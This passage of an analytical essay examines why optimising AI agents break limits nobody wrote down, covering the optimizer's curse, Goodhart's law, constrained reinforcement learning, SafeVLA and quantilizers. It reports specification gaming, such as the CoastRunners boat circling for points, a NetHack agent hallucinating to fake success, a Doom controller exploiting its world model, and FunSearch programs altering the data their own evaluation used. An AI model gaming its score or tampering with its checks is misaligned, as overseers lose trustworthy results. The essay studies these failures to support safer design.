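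Riedmiller recalls that the team added a constraint against using the coils in that way. Dharna and colleagues report that the team removed the coils from the set the controller could use, then retrained it. Both say the controller found another way to do the job.

Degrave and colleagues do not mention the incident, so the evidence is one participant's recollection, with no measurement of the strain. If the recollection is accurate, a separate checker would probably not have helped, because it would have enforced the limits the team had written, and none of them concerned this strain. The simulator, as the paper describes it, models voltages, currents and the balance of forces in the plasma, but not stress in the machine's structure, so a trial run in simulation would also have missed the problem. The traditional method would have avoided the strain even if no one had thought about it, because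 engineers assign the coils before the search begins.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues later made the TCV controllers more accurate and quicker to train, as described in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023). *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the first use of deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak, where the controllers reached their targets from the first discharge. These results are good evidence that such controllers can meet their objectives. But the controller that strained the coils also met its objective, so engineers can learn little from better accuracy about whether other unstated limits remain.

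### Why the best plan sits next to the limit

When a limit restricts performance, the best permitted plan usually runs right at that limit. In the heated tank, the operators' gentle steam heats the liquid at the wall to 115 °C, well below the 130 °C at which it is supposed to decompose. An optimiser that minimises heating time, even with a correct model of the wall, will heat the liquid there to just under 130 °C. If the liquid actually decomposes at 120 °C, the operators would never notice the error because their plan stays below that temperature, but the optimiser's plan would ruin the first batch.

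Dharna and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the board game Diplomacy. Diplodocus, an agent from Meta AI, often played Germany as a naval power, which left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, found this extremely effective but close to all-or-nothing. He suspects he could improve his average results by copying it, but he hates the idea of throwing away games he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues conclude that human experts may keep a wide safety margin to get consistent results, whereas reinforcement learning can learn to use up that margin for a higher average score.

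Losing some games of Diplomacy is acceptable if the average result improves. But in a chemical plant, the safety margin may be all that protects people from a mistake in the safety data, and the agent's reward seldom gives that margin any value.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when a model's estimates are right on average, its estimate for the plan that looks best out of many will usually be too optimistic. Suppose 100 plans all heat the tank in exactly 45 minutes, but the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The plan that looks fastest will, on average, have an estimate of about 40 minutes. With 1,000 plans, the best estimate falls to about 38.5 minutes. That plan looks fastest only because of the error in its estimate, and it will take 45 minutes like the rest. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

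When the estimate concerns a safety limit, the result can be worse than disappointment. Suppose a plan really exceeds the temperature limit by 2 degrees, and the checker's model has normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The plan passes only if the model underestimates the temperature by at least 2 degrees, which happens 2.3% of the time. If the search includes n such plans and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

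1 − (1 − 0.0228)ⁿ.

If a checker catches almost 98% of unsafe plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 21% for 10 unsafe plans and 90% for 100. If the unsafe plans are also faster than every safe one, the agent will choose one whenever any of them passes, so a search that finds 100 of them will end on an unsafe plan nine times out of ten.

An obvious remedy is a safety margin. If the checker accepts only plans with a predicted peak at least 3 degrees below the limit, the model has to be wrong by 5 degrees before one of these plans can pass.

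| Plans 2 degrees over the limit | At least one passes, no margin | At least one passes, 3-degree margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 25% |

The margin works very well until the search becomes very large, and even then a slightly larger margin is enough. To keep the risk at 1%, engineers need a margin of about 1.7 degrees for 100 such plans and 3.6 degrees for a million. On these assumptions, the critics' argument is weaker than it first appears.

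The assumptions are least plausible when the search is wide, because a model usually makes larger errors in conditions for which it has little data. If the standard deviation in those conditions is 2 degrees instead of 1, the 3-degree margin lets at least one of 100 such plans through 46% of the time, up from 0.003%. Engineers could widen the margin wherever the model is less certain, but they would need a reliable way to tell where that is.

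Some errors are also much larger than a normal distribution would suggest. Suppose that for one plan in 1,000, the model leaves out a physical effect and predicts a peak 10 degrees too low. A plan 2 degrees over the limit then appears to be 8 degrees under it and passes despite the margin. If 100 plans are 2 degrees over the limit, the chance that at least one passes because of this error is about 10%. With 1,000 such plans, it is 63%. The tokamak controller's use of the coils was more like this kind of error than a small random one, because the calculation left out the strain.

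### Goodhart's law and omitted objectives

Goodhart's law extends the problem beyond random error. Its usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Dharna and colleagues illustrate it with a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximise its score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

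*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) notes that in 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. One is essentially the optimizer's curse, since choosing the plan with the best measurement also favours plans whose measurement errors make them look better. In another, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at extremes. In the tank, the wall is only 3 degrees hotter than the thermometer reading under gentle steam, but 24 degrees hotter under full steam. An operator with years of correct records from the gentle plan would reasonably regard the thermometer as a good guide to the wall's temperature, but those records don't cover full steam.

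A score can also leave out something its designers care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* uses the established term "negative side effects" for cases where designers omit features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who write contracts, because both have to write terms that stand in for goals nobody can fully translate into rules or rewards.

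An omission can do little harm while an agent is weak and a lot once it becomes more capable. Suppose an agent divides a plant's 100 working hours a week between production and maintenance, and scores one point per production hour. The staff usually schedule 80 hours of production and 20 of maintenance. Each of the first 10 maintenance hours cut adds half a point in later repair costs, and each of the next 10 adds 4 points. The score leaves out these costs, but the real value to the company includes them. An agent that can move only 10 hours to production raises the score from 80 to 90 and the real value from 80 to 85. A more capable agent that can move all 20 hours raises the score to 100, but the real value falls to 55. A trial of the weaker agent would have encouraged the managers to give it more freedom.

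A case from the computer game NetHack fits this pattern. Researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in a dungeon. They guided it with a language model's judgments about what progress in the game looks like. The agent reached a 40% success rate on a task where earlier methods had often failed, but it usually stayed on the first level. It had learned to eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other creatures. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

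Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms in the same software had never found this exploit, and they suspect that their method found it because it explored more deeply. Tests with the older agents would therefore have missed the flaw in the reward. The explanation is a conjecture, but the case is direct evidence that a measure that works under one search method can fail under a stronger one.

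### Searching inside a faulty model

A search can also exploit errors in a model that its designers treat as reality. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate a version of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each image into a short code, and another predicted what would come next. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation, and it scored highly there.

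Dharna and colleagues recount that in early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a controller trained this way can easily find a policy that looks good in the model but fails in the real environment, usually because the policy leads to states unlike the model's training data.

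An engineer who used the model to check this policy would have approved it, because the model predicted that the player would survive. The case is more extreme than most engineering problems, since the controller could also read the model's internal state, and the model was early and simple. Better models have fewer errors of this kind, but a search for high scores still tends to find those that remain.

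Checkers that are trained models have a similar weakness. Researchers on the Rainbow Teaming project used an evolutionary search to find prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe. The collection filled up with prompts that didn't work, until the researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compared answers with each other.

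The search in this project tried to maximise the classifier's score, which is a severe test for any checker. A checker that only accepts or rejects plans gives the search less information, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that an unsafe plan will be accepted. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend loops in which a generator proposes plans and critics check them, and they insist that the critics be sound. That condition matters a great deal. If an unsound critic wrongly accepts 2.3% of unsafe plans, with independent errors, and the generator submits 50 of them, the critic will accept at least one 68% of the time.

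### Limits that protect by accident

A limit may keep a system safe even if its designers added it for another reason. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Batra and colleagues, who trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk. Such simulations normally restart when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra's team removed this rule because they wanted to find as many different gaits as possible.

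The researchers classified gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no robot could walk with a share of zero. After they removed the height rule, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet.

The height rule had excluded a class of movements that the team hadn't considered, and the search found one as soon as the rule was gone. This was not a safety failure, because no one had intended the rule as a safety measure and the researchers were looking for novel behaviour. But industrial equipment can have similar accidental limits. For example, a small steam valve may keep the wall of a tank from overheating, even though the designers chose it only for its price. If engineers fit a larger valve to give an agent more options, the plant loses a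 protection that isn't in any list of constraints.

### Where the argument weakens

The argument from large numbers fails if the model's errors have a firm upper bound. Suppose engineers can show that the model never underestimates the temperature by more than 1.5 degrees. A plan that is 2 degrees over the limit will then never pass, however many such plans the search includes. Requiring the predicted temperature to be at least 1.5 degrees below the limit will stop every unsafe plan. Robust barrier functions rely on bounds of this kind. But the bound has to hold for every plan the agent can consider, and engineers usually estimate it from plans people have already tried.

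It also matters whether the errors are independent. If the error is a fixed but unknown offset in the thermometer, the plans that are 2 degrees over the limit either all pass or all fail, and the chance that any passes stays at 2.3% however many there are. If half the variance of the error is shared by all the plans and half is specific to each, at least one of 100 passes about 38% of the time, compared with 90% for fully independent errors. A million small variations on one plan probably share most of their error, so a very long search through them can be much less dangerous than the table suggests. A search across very different kinds of plan has less of this protection.

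A shared error that wrongly permits one kind of plan lets through every plan of that kind, and running the search again and comparing the results would not reveal it.

The search also favours an unsafe plan only if that plan scores better. If full steam heated the tank more slowly than the tapering plan, an optimiser would not choose it, however wrong the thermometer was. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by rewarding outcomes that unsafe plans don't improve. This is difficult when the objective is speed or output, because plants often increase these by operating closer to their limits.

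An exact checker eliminates false acceptances. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects. One of its tasks was to find large sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Software can check this property exactly, so an odd construction is as trustworthy as a familiar one. Dharna and colleagues quote Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, on the result, the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of such sets. Wide search was an advantage here, and nobody needed to trust the program that carried it out.

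Novikov also saw FunSearch's programs interfere with their own evaluation. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. The mathematical test was exact, but the program could alter the data the test used. An exact checker therefore has to run where the agent can't reach it. It also checks only the properties in its specification, so the plan that strained the tokamak would still have passed an exact test of the machine's coil currents.

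### How common are such failures?

The published cases show that these failures happen, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues asked other researchers for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They sent the request to their own networks, posted it on social media and approached some people they knew had suitable stories. Ten of the 26 accounts come from the public record and the other 16 are new. This is a sensible way to collect examples, but it leaves out the many projects in which an agent searched widely and nothing strange happened, so the collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

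The collection may also miss failures because researchers can only report exploits they noticed. The boat in the lagoon and the robot sliding along on its hips were easy to spot, but strain in a metal structure is much harder to see. The team in Lausanne recognised it because they knew their machine well, and a less experienced team might have reported the same two seconds of stable plasma as a complete success.

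Most of the cases also come from games and simulations, where researchers often gave the agent a rough score and corrected it after seeing the result. Plants and aircraft usually have more written limits and more independent protection, so their failure rate per search is probably lower. But unlike a game, they can't always restart after an exploit. Dharna and colleagues advise developers not to trust a newly designed objective even after extensive experiments. That advice would be hard to follow in a plant that has to keep running.

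## The view that agents can be trained to keep the limits themselves

A checker can enforce only the limits someone has written down. The tokamak controller obeyed every limit its designers set and still strained the machine, and an office agent could send a customer list to a stranger through three calls that are each permitted. A good employee would do neither, because they would understand why the machine and the data need protection. People who favour training hope to give agents the same restraint. An agent that had learned the reason for a limit might respect other limits with the same purpose, including some that nobody thought to write down.

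Training can also change which plans an agent makes. A filter stops a robot in front of a wall, but a robot that has learned to avoid collisions can head for the doorway from the start. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes methods that combine the task and its limits in one training objective instead of adding a filter at deployment.

### A separate budget for harm

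The obvious way to teach an agent a limit is to subtract points when it breaks the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this often works badly. Engineers may know how much harm they can accept, but they can't work out before training which penalty will produce that amount. The agent learns to break the limit anyway if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing useful if it is too large.

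A *constrained Markov decision process* lets engineers state the acceptable amount directly. At each step the agent receives a separate cost c as well as its reward. Training looks for the policy π that

maximises the expected return J(π), subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the budget. For the heated tank, the cost might be 1 for every minute the liquid at the wall is above 130 °C. If we ignore the discount factor γ, a budget of 0.1 would allow an average of one such minute every ten batches.

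Ray and colleagues suggest that safety rules may also be easier to reuse if they are kept separate from the reward. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

*Lagrangian* training still uses a penalty, but software sets its size. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

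where λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the software compares the average cost of recent runs, Ĉ, with the budget and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ − d)).

The price rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below, at a speed set by η.

In the tank example, the hasty plan saved 30 minutes, worth one point each, but overshot the limit by 5 degrees. With a penalty of four points per degree, it still scored higher than the safe plan. Suppose λ starts at 4, η is 0.5 and the budget is an average overshoot of 1 degree per batch. The agent first uses the hasty plan, which exceeds the budget by 4 degrees and so raises λ by 2, to 6. The two plans now score the same. If the agent switches to the safe plan, λ drops to 5.5 and the hasty plan scores higher again. The pattern then repeats every five rounds, because one hasty round raises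 λ to 7.5 and four safe ones bring it back to 5.5.

The overshoot averages exactly 1 degree, as the budget requires, yet the tank is 5 degrees too hot in every fifth round. Real training changes a policy more gradually and can settle on a steadier mixture, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists this kind of oscillation among the method's well-known weaknesses.

The penalty on cost may also start far too low, so that the agent greatly exceeds its cost limit early in training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it. Their algorithm uses runs of the current policy to estimate how small changes to it would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the largest estimated gain in reward among those whose estimated cost stays within the limit. These estimates are reliable only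 near the current policy, so the algorithm also caps at δ how much each update can change the probabilities of the agent's actions.

Achiam and colleagues prove that after such an update

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the new policy to exceed the budget by 140. If a step never costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing. The paper also gives an update that would always satisfy the constraints, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

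OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided simulated tasks for comparing such methods, scoring reward separately from "cost", a measure of unsafe behaviour. The layouts of its 18 benchmark environments changed at the start of every run so that an agent couldn't memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the final policy's performance, its compliance with the limits, and the average cost over all of training. To their surprise, constrained policy optimisation did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. Joshua Achiam, who was first author of the earlier paper on constrained policy optimisation, co-authored this one too.

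### Robots in simulated homes

Researchers have since applied the Lagrangian method to much larger models. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and produces robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. They used 150,000 indoor scenes and focused on five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles no longer in view, fragile objects close together, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

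*SafeVLA* compares its method with FLaRe, which trains the same kind of model only to complete its tasks. The *SafeVLA* website shows a robot without safety training that was told to pick up a bowl. It pushed a cooler along the floor, scattered billiard balls and hit a drawer repeatedly with its arm, but still completed the task.

Zhang and colleagues set the budget for their own model at 20% of FLaRe's cost, and obtained these results:

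| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, while success rose slightly on each. A version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty did worse on the first task, succeeding 75% of the time at a cost of 4.8. These results support the view that agents can learn restraint without becoming useless.

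These results also show that an agent learns to keep to whatever budget its trainers choose. On the first task, FLaRe levelled off at about 11.6 violations per run during training, so SafeVLA's budget was about 2.3. SafeVLA's 1.9 is within that budget, though few people would want a robot that commits nearly two violations per search. When Zhang and colleagues halved the budget, violations fell further and the success rate dropped a little.

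The success rates also include runs with violations. Tayal and Nambi, who were testing a competing method, counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without violations. By this standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of search runs, with almost the same average cost as in the original paper. If the two tests are comparable, the robot found the object but broke a limit in more than a quarter of runs.

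### What an average permits

The constraint in these methods applies to the average over many runs, so it does little to limit the harm in the worst ones. Suppose the limit is an average harm score of 0.1 per run. One household robot bumps into furniture, which scores 1, in one run out of ten. Another never touches the furniture but spills hot oil, which scores 10, in one run out of a hundred. Both robots average exactly 0.1, so both meet the limit.

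| Measure | One run in 10 costs 1 | One run in 100 costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a run costs 5 or more | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 10 |

Ray and colleagues mention two alternatives, which are to constrain the probability of a high cost or the average cost of the worst runs. Engineers can tell these robots apart with either constraint, but only if they choose the threshold well. For example, the average cost of the worst 10% of runs is the same for both robots, because the runs with spilled oil are averaged with nine times as many harmless ones.

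Engineers could instead give the spill a higher cost, but even at 1,000, the same budget would permit one spill in 10,000 runs. A budget of zero would in principle rule out violations, since costs are never negative. But in Lagrangian training the weight on costs could then never fall, and every accidental violation would raise it, so the agent might end up too cautious to do its job. Trainers also have to estimate the average cost from a limited number of runs, and an accident that happens once in 10,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000.

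*VLSA* (2025) raises this objection against SafeVLA, arguing that reinforcement learning alone usually treats safety as a soft objective. It also points out that retraining a large model is expensive, and proposes a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot operates.

SafeVLA did better on rare, severe failures than its training objective required. The objective limited only the average safety cost, so it would have allowed a policy with the same average and a few disastrous runs. Zhang and colleagues report that no run in their plotted test results had a safety cost above 10, and that FLaRe's worst run had a cost about 35 times as high as SafeVLA's worst. The plot almost certainly leaves out the task of finding an object and picking it up, since the average cost on that task was 8.1.

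Tayal and Nambi try to avoid trading reward against cost. Their method learns to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Training rewards only progress on the task when it can, and only a return to safety when it can't. In all five of their simulated tests, this gave lower costs and more successes than SafeVLA's method. On one navigation task, for example, the average cost fell from 14.6 to 6.9 and success rose from 34% to 54%. That cost is still far from zero, and because the learned estimate contains errors, Tayal and Nambi present safety as a measured result, not a guarantee.

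### Teaching rules to language models

Reinforcement learning with costs teaches an agent what to avoid but not why. Developers can also give a language model the reasons, because it can work with written rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a model that criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained on the revised answers. Later, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

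OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a way to train models to reason about the rules before they answer. Developers collect examples in which a model has the rules in its prompt and refers to them in its reasoning. They then delete the rules from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with another model scoring the answers against the rules. OpenAI claims that this makes models harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests, and that the improvement extends to situations unlike those in training. OpenAI is assessing its own method here, and the assessment mostly concerns replies to users, which are much easier to take back than actions in a plant.

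Planning problems are a stricter test because software can check every answer. *SafeGen-LLM* trained models on four kinds of problem, such as stacking blocks in a safe order, with each supporting block placed before the blocks it supports, and loading a ferry without exceeding its capacity. The models first learned to imitate plans that a conventional planner had found and a validator had approved. They then wrote several plans of their own for each problem, and the validator's findings determined the rewards.

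A plan that broke a safety rule always received a lower reward than one that obeyed the rules but didn't reach its goal, so the model could never gain by breaking a rule to reach the goal. Plans that failed received higher rewards the further they got before their first error. The researchers measured this progress against the length of a known solution, because otherwise the model could have raised its reward by writing shorter plans.

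After the imitation stage, the larger of two models trained on all four kinds of problem solved 87% of 200 new problems and broke a safety rule in 4%. After reinforcement learning, it solved 95.5% and broke a rule in one plan. The model had trained only on problems in a formal notation. When the same problems were written in ordinary sentences, which is how people usually give such limits to an agent, it broke a safety rule in eight of the 200 plans.

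The gains also came on new problems of familiar kinds, so they don't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar rule. Adding an outside checker that sent back faulty plans raised the success rate to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. With the same checker, the original model solved only 25%, despite averaging more than four attempts. At least on these problems, a checker was much more useful with an agent that had learned most of the rules.

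### Harm during training

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and on a real robot these can be dangerous. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people nearby. Gao and colleagues add that a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state it can't continue from. Even rare mistakes add up over a long training run. SafeVLA's shorter runs lasted 15 million steps, and a real robot that hit something once every thousand steps would collide 15,000 times over such a run.

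*Safe exploration* is the study of how agents can learn without causing such harm. The simplest approach is to train them in simulation, where collisions don't matter. Zhang and colleagues transferred a policy trained this way to a real two-armed robot for a pick-up task, and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. However, separate software first converted the camera images into object positions, and they give no violation rate for the real robot. One task is weak evidence that agents trained in simulation will generally stay within limits on real robots.

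Where no good simulator exists, *SafeDojo* (2026) has the agent practise inside a video model trained to predict the results of the robot's actions. The model estimates progress and the risk of collision. Practising inside the model avoids real accidents, but the agent may learn to exploit errors in the predictions, as the controller in the imitation of Doom did.

Agents can also learn entirely from records of past operation, a method called *offline reinforcement learning*. Qi and colleagues consider it ideal for fields such as healthcare and industrial control because it removes the physical risk of exploration. But they warn that the agent may behave unpredictably if conditions differ even slightly from those in the records. A wide search makes such differences more likely because it is meant to find plans that nobody has recorded.

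Engineers can also keep a safety filter in place while the agent learns. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that even approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training. When the filters were permissive enough, the agents performed as well as or better than those trained with ordinary constrained methods. This is a convincing reply for hazards that a filter can recognise, but the filter offers no more protection during training than afterwards against hazards nobody has written down.

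### Does learned restraint carry over?

An agent that searches widely will meet situations that its trainers didn't prepare it for. Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version of this by changing the colours, lighting and materials in their simulated homes. With new colours, the average cost, which measures safety violations, rose from 1.9 to 3.1 for finding an object and from 0.4 to 1.8 for picking one up. Both were still well below FLaRe's costs in normal conditions, so most of the benefit remained. But violations on the pick-up task rose more than fourfold, even though new colours don't make a home more dangerous.

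Tayal and Nambi found a similar weakness when they tested SafeVLA's method on another robot, where new colours raised the average safety cost from 14.6 to 22.6. They explain that Lagrangian training tunes a single penalty weight to the costs that arise during training, and nothing readjusts that weight afterwards. With their own method, the cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8.

The results were more encouraging when Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar instructions and goals that they almost never achieved. FLaRe's average safety-violation score rose to 71.7, while SafeVLA's was 2.2 because it usually explored cautiously for a while and then stopped moving. This suggests that SafeVLA had learned something more general than safe routes to familiar goals.

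The model's safety still depended on the hazards it met in training. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train it in simple one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard, its safety penalty when finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. The model did not learn to be careful around things it had never been penalised for hitting.

This seriously weakens the hope that training will cover unwritten limits. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that constrained learning only moves the problem, since people must now specify costs as well as rewards and can get either wrong. They reply that agents could learn costs from human judgments, much as they already learn rewards. That would help with limits people recognise when they see them broken, but only if the judges notice the harm. Judges who saw only the tank's thermometer would approve of full steam, and an agent trained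 on their judgments would learn to use full steam.

A language-model agent can also draw on the text it learned from, which includes a great deal about burnt food, broken machines and other things that go wrong. It might therefore suspect that full steam will scorch the liquid at the wall, even if no rule or penalty applies to the wall. The case for training is most plausible here, but it depends on the agent acting on that suspicion even when the faster plan would earn a higher score, and knowing about a hazard doesn't ensure that the agent will avoid it.

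## The view that the search should stay narrow and people should approve the plans

Operators also avoid hazards they know nothing about. Over thousands of batches, they have dropped plans that damaged something from the plant's routine, whether or not anyone worked out why. People who hold the most cautious of the four views want to keep this protection, so they would restrict agents to plans close to established practice and have a person approve each plan before the agent carries it out.

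The two restrictions support each other, because people can judge a plan only if they can predict what it will do. The traditional method of controlling a tokamak begins with an assignment of coils that an engineer can check, but the neural network that controlled the tokamak contains no plan that a reviewer can read.

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, offers some support for this view. It had 226 newcomers write instructions for language models that planned robot routes. Dicke concludes that the models could plan simple tasks alone, but that on complex tasks people had to take back the planning and narrow the range of possible solutions with detailed guidance. People may now need to do this less often, because newer models have overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model in the study.

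### Ways to narrow a search

The bluntest method is to limit the range of each action, as Google did with its data-centre cooling agent. If operators have never opened the steam valve beyond 60%, engineers can prevent the agent from doing so. This limits each setting but not the sequence of settings, so the agent could still hold the valve at 60% for half an hour, which no operator has done.

Trainers can instead penalise an agent for departing from what people have done. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad family of such methods. These methods rely on the fact that the closer a policy stays to a safe one, the less its risk can exceed the safe policy's. But choosing the right size of penalty is as hard here as it is when penalising an agent for breaking limits.

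In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) also points out that adding points for imitation to points for performance may still lead an agent to choose an action that no demonstrator ever took. There is then no limit to the possible loss. For example, if full steam earns 30 points for saving 30 minutes and loses 10 for being unfamiliar, the agent will choose it.

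Another approach is to prefer plans that people expect, but the expected plan is sometimes unsafe. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to hand someone a box. The person expects to receive it at the nearer of two spots, next to a cup. The person may not realise that there is water in the cup, and the robot might knock it over and cause an electric shock.

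Their robot therefore uses two models, its own and an estimate of what the person believes. It looks for the plan that scores highest in the person's model among those that score at least a fraction δ of the best possible score in its own. If δ is 0.9 and the best possible score is 100, a plan must score at least 90 in the robot's model. Suppose placing the box by the cup scores 95 there when the cup is empty and 40 when it is full. The robot can then consider that plan only when the cup is empty.

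This works if the robot's model is accurate and unsafe plans score badly in it, as Hanni and colleagues assume. But if the model of the tank leaves out the hot wall, full steam gets the best score. The operators' gentle plan, which takes twice as long, might then fall below the 90% threshold, and the method would rule it out even though it is safe.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a method with a worst case that engineers can calculate. Jessica Taylor developed the method, called a *quantilizer*, at MIRI. It starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as how often human operators would choose each one. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q of that distribution.

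Suppose operators have made 100,000 plans for heating the tank, and one of them causes an accident. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the fastest 1,000. If the harmful plan is among them, the chance of picking it is 1 in 1,000. If the harmful plan were the fastest, an ordinary optimiser would pick it every time.

The general bound follows from the rule. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Therefore

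Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose the operators' heating times are normally distributed with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

| q | Average heating time | Highest possible accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the operators) | 60.0 min | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 51.2 min | 1 in 10,000 |
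| 0.01 | 46.7 min | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 43.2 min | 1 in 100 |

The first tenfold increase in the permitted risk saves almost 9 minutes, but the third saves only 3.5.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the operators' own accident rate. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1 in 100,000, a plant would need about 300,000 batches without an accident, which would take 82 years at ten batches a day. T2 Laboratories had made 174 batches before the one that exploded, so its record was compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 58. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the bound is 100 times that rate, which is more than 1 and so gives no useful guarantee.

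*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes two parts of this risk. *Contamination* refers to unsafe outputs that a safety test already lets through, and *amplification* to the extra weight that optimisation then puts on them. Staying close to a reference distribution limits amplification, but it can't remove contamination. If operators already run a hazardous process, an agent that stays close to their practice will run it too.

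The bound also requires that benefits the score leaves out don't offset harms it leaves out. An accident rate satisfies this, because no plan has a negative chance of an accident. But suppose half the operators' plans have large unscored benefits, and the other half have equally large unscored harms. These effects average to zero, so the operators appear harmless, yet a quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half. Carey proves that if unscored effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

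The bound also covers only a single choice. Over 1,000 batches, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per batch becomes a 63% chance of at least one accident, compared with 1% for the operators. If an agent applies the rule separately to each step of a plan, the factors multiply, so two steps with q = 0.01 could raise the risk by a factor of up to 10,000. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

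Carey tested approximate quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. Agents trained only to maximise the score did well on it but badly at the real task, where the quantilizers outperformed them in all three cases. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human records only at making a simulated robot hop, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Lack of data may be one reason, since the best 1% of Carey's 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games. In a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, one author says that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

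Prinster and colleagues offer a more practical, related method. They also limit how many times more likely a new policy can be than a safe policy to take any given action, but they use data to set the limit. They estimate the violation rate under each possible limit from the safe policy's recorded actions and violations, giving more weight to the actions the new policy favours. They then choose the loosest limit at which the estimated rate, corrected for the small sample, is one the user will accept.

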